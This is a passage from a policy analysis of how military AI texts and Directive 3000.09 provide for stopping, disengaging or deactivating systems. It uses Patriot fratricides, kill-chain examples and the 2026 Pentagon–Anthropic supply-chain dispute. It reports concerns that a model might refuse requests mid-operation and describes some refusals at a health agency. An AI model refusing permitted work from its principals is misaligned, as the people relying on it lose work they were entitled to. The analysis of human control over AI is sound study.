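| Withdraw every battery | saves the crew | saves the pilot | none from Patriot |

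Withdrawal is the only stop that would certainly have saved all three airmen, but on 22 March commanders had no wartime shootdown to justify it. They did have earlier warnings. The Defense Science Board found that the identification equipment had performed poorly in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had pushed through a proper fix. If the army had treated that poor performance as "unintended behaviour", it could have repaired the equipment before the war, when withdrawing a battery would not have left anyone undefended.

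### When withdrawal removes protection

Withdrawing every Patriot battery after the Tornado was shot down in 2003 would also have put troops and civilians in Kuwait at risk from any later missiles. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion, and the Defense Science Board judged eight of the engagements successful and the ninth probably so. The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units, so even a very rare error was likely to occur somewhere.

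Ship defences pose the same problem with less time to react. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship's Phalanx, an automatic gun that shoots down approaching missiles, was on standby. This was not because of a fault, but it left the sailors as unprotected as if the gun had been withdrawn for one. A clause that required navies to switch off such a gun at the first sign of a fault could lead to more deaths than it prevented, if missiles were a real threat and the fault was rare.

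Whether to withdraw a system depends partly on the current threat. Suppose a base defence wrongly shoots down a friendly aircraft once in 100 days and stops an attack that would kill ten people once in 20 days. Over 100 days, keeping it on loses one aircraft and saves 50 people. If a ceasefire cuts the attacks to one in 1,000 days, the defence saves only one person on average over the same period, and the case for withdrawal is much stronger. Commanders therefore need to review the decision regularly as the threat changes.

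Limiting a function often works better than leaving it fully on or turning it off. Stumborg and colleagues treat adjusting a system's degree of autonomy as a separate requirement from deactivating it. A battery could fire automatically at fast, steeply falling ballistic missiles and need a person's approval for anything else. It could also stop firing into a corridor that friendly aircraft use. Limits by category fail when the software misclassifies an aircraft, as it did with the F/A-18. A geographical limit would have worked better in that case, provided the pilot stayed inside the corridor.

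Such a limit would count as a response under the open-ended wording of NATO's clause and the Political Declaration. Under the American clause, the department could argue that it had "disengaged" the system from one task, in the pilot's sense of the word. The UK rule is stricter because a system outside its acceptable bounds must come out of use. A British officer who wanted to keep part of a ship's defence running would have to argue that the remaining functions were still within bounds, or use the provision for departing from requirements.

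### Can a supplier switch off a deployed model?

In 2026 the Pentagon ordered a withdrawal because of a dispute with a supplier, a reason the stop clauses do not mention. Anthropic, an American AI company, makes Claude, the language model inside Maven. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers. The terms of use prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for either.

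According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 24 February Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for some. The department then designated the company under two separate laws. Anthropic (2026) states in its appeal brief that it received one determination, dated 3 March, only on 19 March.

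At first the two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic could interfere with a model that the department was already running. The department's risk assessment, a four-page memorandum, relied on the claim that the company had backdoor access. Anthropic replied that it had none, that its limits on use were purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcement, and that it could not directly see how the department used Claude. Claude Gov records risk scores for the requests it receives, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitoring cannot block anything. The government later dropped its claim. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic lacks such access, and noted that the government had conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model.

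A supplier without a switch can still affect a model. Its training choices can make the model refuse some requests, and it can offer updates or end the contract. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the designations on 25 September. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority thought it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) reports the conclusion that training alone could constrain operations, even if the company had no access afterwards.

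The evidence about refusals is thin. The government pointed to a health agency where Claude had refused some researchers' requests, but the California court found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to resolve the problem. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the appeals court also had evidence that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would breach its terms. That is hard to reconcile with the public statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company had "never raised objections to particular military operations". The conflict matters because a company that objects to a named operation seems much more likely to obstruct it.

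The department feared that people might die if a model refused to cooperate in the middle of an operation, and that worry is still reasonable in principle. A refusal is harder to plan for than a switch, because nobody chooses the moment. Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses of a tool that missions depend on. But refusal is a property of the model, which a buyer can test before relying on it. Any supplier's model may refuse or fail, so there is reason to have a fallback ready.

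### A ban with a phase-out

Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department off Claude. The law blog Notice & Comment describes how the department invoked a rarely used supply chain law rather than winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement. The war in Iran began within days, and the government went on using Claude Gov, reportedly including inside Maven. The appeals court saw no conflict between this continued use and calling the company a risk, because it regarded the remaining work as limited. But the California judge noted that the department had kept negotiating with Anthropic immediately after the ban, and she saw no sign that it genuinely feared sabotage.

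According to Mondaq, the department set itself a deadline of 30 September 2026 to end all activities related to Anthropic, seven months after the President ordered it to stop immediately. A faster withdrawal may have been possible, but the department was fighting a war and had no evidence that Claude was malfunctioning, so it had good reason to take its time. If Claude had started reporting launchers that did not exist, headquarters could have stopped using it within hours and accepted slower planning. The phase-out shows that replacing a model throughout a large organisation takes much longer than banning it. A ministry that relies on withdrawal to comply with its stop clause should know how long it would take to stop using the system and how long to restore the lost capability.

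The courts have split over the government's two designations of Anthropic. On 27 August the California court struck down the one made under a law about "adversaries" and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. Its permanent injunction remains in place. The D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the other designation, made under a law that covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product. It saw no link to the company's speech and attributed the designation to the failed contract negotiations. The same court had refused to suspend that designation in April (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The judges were reluctant to manage how the department obtains "vital AI technology during an active military conflict", according to quotations in the Civil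 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive. The designation stays in force until the court agrees to rehear the case. According to Mondaq, contractors do not have to remove Claude unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing, so the department still has to give the order contract by contract.

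Ministries can avoid some dependence on suppliers through their contracts. Under the British rules, teams should consider long-term access to the data, algorithms and models they buy, and check that foreign export controls leave the ministry free to maintain, modify and operate them. A ministry that holds its own copy of a model and decides when to install updates does not depend on the supplier's goodwill from day to day. This also limits what the supplier can do about a fault. If Anthropic discovered that Claude Gov was mislabelling vehicles, it could not switch the model off or see which headquarters were using it for targeting. It would have to warn the department, which would have to find those headquarters itself.

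## How does a text's scope limit what its stop commitment can mean?

The American principles, NATO's strategy and the Political Declaration apply to anything an armed force does with AI, from missile seekers to payroll. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 and the UN draft apply only to weapons, though some of those weapons contain no AI. A stop commitment covers only equipment within its text's scope, and its wording has to make sense for all of that equipment.

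### Texts on all military AI

The American principles apply to "AI capabilities", NATO's to "AI applications", and the Declaration's stopping measure to "military AI capabilities". None of these phrases is limited to equipment that carries a weapon, so all three texts cover the planning tool that mislabels grain lorries.

These texts apply to one department, one alliance and its members, and the states that endorsed the Declaration. There were 58 endorsing states on 27 November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

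All three are limited to "AI", a loosely defined term. The Declaration describes AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that would otherwise need human intelligence, such as recognising patterns. American law defines it as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, adopts that definition, though it is newer than the 2020 principles.

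An old heat-seeking missile "decides" where to fly only in a very loose sense, and the American statute also describes systems that build models of what they perceive, so a simple seeker almost certainly falls outside its scope. A seeker that compares the view ahead with a stored picture is harder to classify. A ministry that did not want to apply its stop clause to such a missile could describe the seeker as image matching and omit the term "AI" from its documents.

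### Directive 3000.09 and its seven exclusions

The U.S. Department of Defense directive covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems" from design to use in the field. It binds only Pentagon organisations, so it does not apply to a drone that an intelligence agency flies. Its categories depend on who selects the target, not on whether the weapon uses AI, so it covers older fire-and-forget missiles that the AI texts leave out.

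It then lists seven things to which it does not apply. Four of them are munitions or the remains of munitions:

- Unguided munitions. This settles the case of the artillery shell, which the AI clauses leave to argument.
- Munitions that an operator guides by hand, with laser- and wire-guided types as the examples. An operator who is still steering can steer away, so a rule on ending the engagement would add little.
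- Mines, which have their own treaties.
- Unexploded ordnance. A missile that ends its engagement by landing as a dud leaves the directive's scope at that moment, and nothing in the termination rule requires the wreck to be harmless.

A software update can take a munition out of the exclusion for hand-guided munitions. An attack drone that a pilot steers into its target over an optical fibre is probably outside the directive. If engineers add a program that steers the last 200 metres, the drone becomes a semi-autonomous weapon and the termination rule applies to it, although the airframe, warhead and pilot have not changed.

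The other three exclusions mostly concern equipment that works before or alongside the weapon. They cover unarmed platforms, such as the drone that films the valley; cyberspace capabilities; and "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", such as the planning tool.

The directive's purpose is wider than its scope. It aims to reduce "unintended engagements", meaning force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. Hitting a grain lorry by mistake is an unintended engagement whether the error was in the missile's seeker or in the software at headquarters, but the directive's rules apply only to the missile.

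Whether the directive applies can depend on where the software runs. The directive's definition of semi-autonomous weapon systems includes those that use autonomy for "cuing potential targets to operators" or "prioritizing selected targets". A vehicle recogniser built into an air-defence battery therefore falls under the directive as part of a weapon. The same recogniser running on a headquarters server and sending its results to an analyst is probably not a weapon system.

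### The UN draft's "functionally integrated combination"

The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS, the UN expert group, does not require a system to use AI either. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of at least one weapon with technological components. Together these can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator intervening "in the execution of these tasks". The parts do not have to be in the same casing or even the same country, so a server 300 km from the launcher could be one of them.

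Three clauses add to the description. The first says that it covers a weapon even if an operator has set "the parameters of the target(s)". The second says that it also covers a weapon used only to damage objects or to injure. The third lets states change the description later and exclude "certain types of systems". A government that wants its missile defences left out could use this third clause during the two further years of talks.

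The first rider could lead the UN draft and the US directive to classify the same weapon differently. Suppose an operator sends a group of drones against a particular tank formation. Under the directive, the formation is a "specific target group", so the drones are semi-autonomous. Under the UN draft, one could argue that the operator has only set parameters and that the drones select the individual tanks, which would make them autonomous. The deactivation clause would apply under this reading of the UN draft but not under the directive's classification.

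### Other guidance

Other documents divide in the same way, between AI in general and weapons, though two of them differ in other respects:

- REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague in 2023, has produced documents on AI across the military domain, so they include decision support.
- The UN General Assembly's resolutions on AI in the military domain, which began in 2024, are equally broad, and it deals with lethal autonomous weapons in separate resolutions.
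- The British rules in JSP 936 cover weapons and decision support, under a standard that The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives as "appropriate human oversight".
- The French defence ethics committee's 2021 opinion concerns autonomy in lethal weapons, so a planning tool falls outside it.
- Japan's 2025 guideline on AI in defence equipment concerns research and development, so it offers little to a unit that needs to stop using a fielded system.
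- Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) covers AI generally, but it is a technical report and gives no orders to units.

### Five cases against five texts

In the table, "covered" means that the text's stopping provision applies to the case, whether or not anyone could physically stop the equipment. Each answer is based on the quoted words.

| Case | US principles | NATO strategy | Political Declaration | Directive 3000.09 | UN draft, December 2025 |
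|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire-and-forget missile without AI | Not covered: "AI capabilities" | Not covered: "AI applications" | Not covered: "military AI capabilities" | Covered: "fire and forget" munitions | Not covered if the crew chose the target: "select" |
| Missile with AI guidance, in flight | Unclear: "deployed systems" | Unclear: "systems" | Unclear: "deployed systems" | Covered: "guided munitions" | Unclear: who does the "select" part? |
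| Loitering munition | Covered if it uses AI: "deployed systems" | Covered if it uses AI: "systems" | Covered if it uses AI: "deployed systems" | Covered unless "manually guided" | Covered if it attacks "without intervention" |
| Target-nominating tool | Covered: "AI capabilities" | Covered: "AI applications" | Covered: "military AI capabilities" | Not covered: "not weapon systems" | Not covered: it does not "engage" |
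| Whole-system withdrawal | Covered: "deactivate deployed systems" | Covered: "deactivation of systems" | Covered: "deactivating deployed systems" | Covered for weapons with AI, through the reprinted US principle | Unclear: "can be deactivated" |

No text covers all five cases. Directive 3000.09 covers the older missile but not the target-nominating tool, while the three AI texts cover the tool but not the missile. The United States has both kinds of text, so it has some stopping provision for all five. A NATO member with no weapons directive of its own has no political commitment about the older missile, only the law of war.

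The loitering munition is the only case that every text covers, at least conditionally. It is a weapon, often carries AI, and may well choose its own target. This probably helps explain why examples of a human "off switch" so often feature a drone, but what is true of a drone may not hold for the other cases in the table.

The weapons texts provide less for withdrawal than they appear to. The directive has no rule of its own about taking a type of weapon out of service. For new autonomous weapons that need senior review, officials must verify before fielding that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors". This requirement is about repair, and units could keep using the weapon until the repair arrives. A state can satisfy the UN draft's deactivation clause by putting a self-destruct timer on each munition, even if it has no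 way to tell its units to stop launching them.

### Why a broad text needs a general verb

Drafters who want one sentence to cover every use of AI need a verb that fits all of them. "Terminate the engagement" would be a clear instruction to the crew of the two drones, but it would mean nothing for payroll software and very little for a tool that has only put a lorry on a list. "Deactivate" applies to anything that runs, and "disengage" is flexible enough to fit most other cases.

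Nobody can test compliance without first choosing a meaning for "disengage". A tester can measure the directive's limits on time and area, but "disengaging" a planning tool could mean switching off the model, hiding the labels or telling the staff to ignore them. Each of these would satisfy the sentence, and each would leave a different number of lorries on the target list.

The British rules complicate this argument because they are both broad and firm. A system outside its acceptable bounds "must be taken out of use", whether it is a missile or a chatbot. The rule works because an armed force can stop using any equipment it owns, but it does not cover a missile already launched. Withdrawal is the one act that every system allows, so a broad text can require it without being vague. If the other stop clauses were meant to require more than withdrawal, a single verb would not have been enough,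 and they would have needed to name separate acts for munitions, software and output.

Broader texts also tend to take a weaker legal form. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memorandum with six tenets of responsible AI, which grew out of the ethical principles and include real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on 10 of the more than 300 current AI projects. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the project continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction.

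Ten projects are too few to represent 300, some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least first steps. The answers about monitoring still matter for stopping, because an armed force that doesn't monitor a planning tool will learn about a fault from somebody like the scout, if at all. Directive 3000.09 applies to much less equipment, but it names officials and requires reviews and tests.

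### When separate tools and weapons form one chain

Armies increasingly connect their equipment so that one program's output becomes the next one's input. The steps from finding a target to striking it are called the kill chain. Suppose a grain lorry passes through the following American kill chain.

| Link | What happens | American text on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Unarmed drone | films the lorry | AI principles, if the drone uses AI |
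| Recognition software | labels it a launcher | AI principles |
| Officer | approves the strike | none of the stop provisions, only duties on people |
| Missile without AI | flies to the lorry | Directive 3000.09 |

The missile reaches the target that the officer selected, inside the permitted area and on time, so there is no reason under the termination rule to end its flight. The recognition software has shown unintended behaviour, and the department can switch it off within minutes, but the missile continues its flight and kills the lorry driver. The department has still complied with both texts.

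Each link has a rule, but neither text connects a fault in the second link to a stop in the fourth. That connection has to come from an order, such as "abort every weapon that is acting on this software's nominations", and from records that show which weapons those are. The legal duty to cancel an attack does connect them, because it depends on what people have learned about the target, but it helps only if that information reaches someone who can still stop the attack.

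If the army removes the officer and the software sends targets straight to the launcher, the two together can select and engage targets without further intervention, which meets the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system. For the term "weapon system", the directive refers to the Pentagon's dictionary, which defines it as a combination of weapons and the related equipment they need. On that reading, the software has become part of the weapon, and the exclusion no longer applies to it. The directive also requires senior approval for an autonomous weapon made by modifying an existing non-autonomous one, unless an exception applies, and connecting a launcher to such software looks like a modification.

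The UN phrase "functionally integrated" fits this case even better, but the draft gives no test for it. One possible test is whether the rest of the combination could still identify, select and engage targets without the component. If a battery can't choose a target without the server, the server is integrated. A weather feed would not be, since the battery could still choose targets without it, only less accurately. Engineers could defeat a test applied to one component at a time by installing three recognition programs that each do the whole job, because removing any one would change nothing. States would have to apply the test to all three together.

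The officer's approval therefore has a large effect on which texts apply. If the officer clicks to approve each target, the chain is a tool that the weapons texts don't cover, followed by an ordinary missile. Without the click, the chain is an autonomous weapon, subject to a deactivation clause in the Geneva text and senior review under the US one. An officer who spends 20 seconds on each of 12 targets has intervened 12 times in four minutes, and neither text sets a minimum for how much thought an intervention requires. According to NDTV, the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine foresees an AI agent starting each action while the officer only monitors. In that case, the better view is that nobody has intervened unless the officer does something.

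### Should the chain count as a weapon system?

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, proposes that the Pentagon close this gap by extending its definition of "autonomous weapon system" to "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether the agent is in a munition or is software that directs a whole force. The paper argues that the directive already defines these systems by what they do, so the definition should also cover software that does the same thing.

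The paper's evidence comes mainly from Ukraine, where drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides. Ukraine fields around 400 types of drone, and its Delta software shows their video and positions on one map. A typical strike with one small drone takes three to six people, and the paper predicts that software will take over much of that work, including decisions across the whole chain. The forecast is plausible, but the paper is inconsistent about the present. It states in one place that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

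The proposal also has a narrow and a wide version. The definition covers only agents that select and engage targets by themselves, which leaves out a tool whose nominations a person approves. But the paper then adds that the directive would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which would include the planning tool and perhaps a program that schedules fuel deliveries to a missile battery. The wide version would change a great deal, while the narrow one probably adds little, because a fully automatic chain already meets the directive's definition.

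The wide version is attractive because it would extend stopping requirements to the software that directs weapons and helps plan their use. Software that directs 40 drones would have to end engagements that go beyond the permitted time or area, or ask a person before continuing. A stop at the top of the chain would then have to reach the weapons at the bottom, which no American text explicitly requires. The planning tool would also have to give operators clear procedures to deactivate its functions, a rule that now applies only to weapons.

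Such software changes often, and the directive requires a new senior review when a modified autonomous weapon's algorithms or intended targets differ substantially from what officials approved. Suppose a fully automatic headquarters platform replaces 16 models a year, and four of the replacements are substantial changes. Three senior officials would have to approve each of the four before development, and three again before fielding. They would either delay the updates or start classifying most changes as minor. The CSIS paper's main purpose is to get such software into service faster, but it does not explain how that fits with the reviews its definition would require.

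Just Security argues for updating the definitions without an overhaul. It proposes that the Pentagon specify how tightly an operator must define a "specific target group" and decide how to classify AI agents that plan and carry out several steps. It argues that loose terms already cause trouble because officials and commentators mix up the categories and companies describe their products in whatever words win contracts. It also accepts part of CSIS's premise, since it expects that autonomy may no longer be found mainly in the weapon system.

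So the disagreement is over whether to stretch the existing term or give upstream software a separate category. A separate category seems better for a stop commitment. If "weapon system" covered the drone, the launcher, the map and the ranking software, an order to deactivate the weapon system would be about as unclear as the commander's "stop it". A planning tool needs rules about recalling lists, while a missile needs rules about ending its flight. But CSIS is right about the fully automatic chain, and the Pentagon could remove any doubt by stating that software which sends targets to a weapon without a person's approval is part of that weapon.

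Congress has considered the separate route. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to establish or revise guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The bill lists operational planning, target development, engagement recommendations and weaponeering, which is the choice of weapon for a target. That list describes the planning tool almost exactly without calling it a weapon. Whether the bill would help the lorry driver depends on the guidelines, since software could meet a rule on testing or training and still offer no way to recall its nominations.

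### The order to update Directive 3000.09

The White House memorandum of June 2026 allowed 90 days for updating the directive, and that period ended on 3 September. The update must account for fast-changing AI and ensure the deliberate adoption of systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities".

No updated directive had appeared publicly by 4 December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the January 2023 edition is still the latest public one. The department may have finished a new edition and withheld it, as it did with the targeting doctrine it revised in April. But the 2023 edition was cleared for public release, which makes a delay somewhat more likely than a secret edition. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law requires the Secretary of Defense to tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, with a description and reasons,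 so members of Congress should find out before the public does.

The memorandum contains nothing on ending engagements or deactivating weapons. Its nearest equivalent is "controllability", which the White House defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and "take corrective action as needed". This requirement covers all AI that the national security agencies adopt, including decision-support software and systems run by intelligence agencies, so its scope is wider than that of the Pentagon's principles. It also applies in more situations, because corrective action does not depend on unintended behaviour and could follow a bad order or a misread map. But "corrective action" is even vaguer than "disengage or deactivate", and would include a software patch released a month later.

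The memorandum is much more specific about who must not be able to stop a system. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The motive is clear enough after the department's quarrel with Anthropic. The approval exception most naturally applies only to modifications, so a supplier could not hold a remote off switch even for use at the government's request. The supplier is often the first to find a fault, because it sees the same model fail for other customers. Under this rule it could warn the department but could not disable the system, so the ability to deactivate it would have to remain entirely within the armed forces.

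A different document may set the rules for software used upstream of weapons. The memorandum ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within 90 days. If either includes a stop rule for planning tools, the directive could keep excluding systems that are not weapon systems without leaving those tools uncovered. If the rule is in the annex, outsiders might never be able to confirm it.

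The passages to check first in a new edition are the 2023 text's rule that a weapon must "terminate the engagement" or request input from its operator, its reprint of the AI principle with the words "disengage or deactivate", and its exclusion for systems that are not weapon systems. Removing the reprinted principle would not repeal it, since it rests on a separate 2020 memorandum, but would take the stop clause out of the rules that weapons programmes follow.

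Meanwhile, Secretary Pete Hegseth created Project Agincourt on 30 September 2026 to prepare an autonomous warfare command by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The next day, the Army issued guidance to speed up the fielding of autonomous artillery and missile fire, combat vehicles and reconnaissance systems by fiscal year 2028, which also begins in October 2027. Programmes on that timetable must soon decide whether their weapons will carry a receiver, and the only public directive they can design to is the one from 2023.
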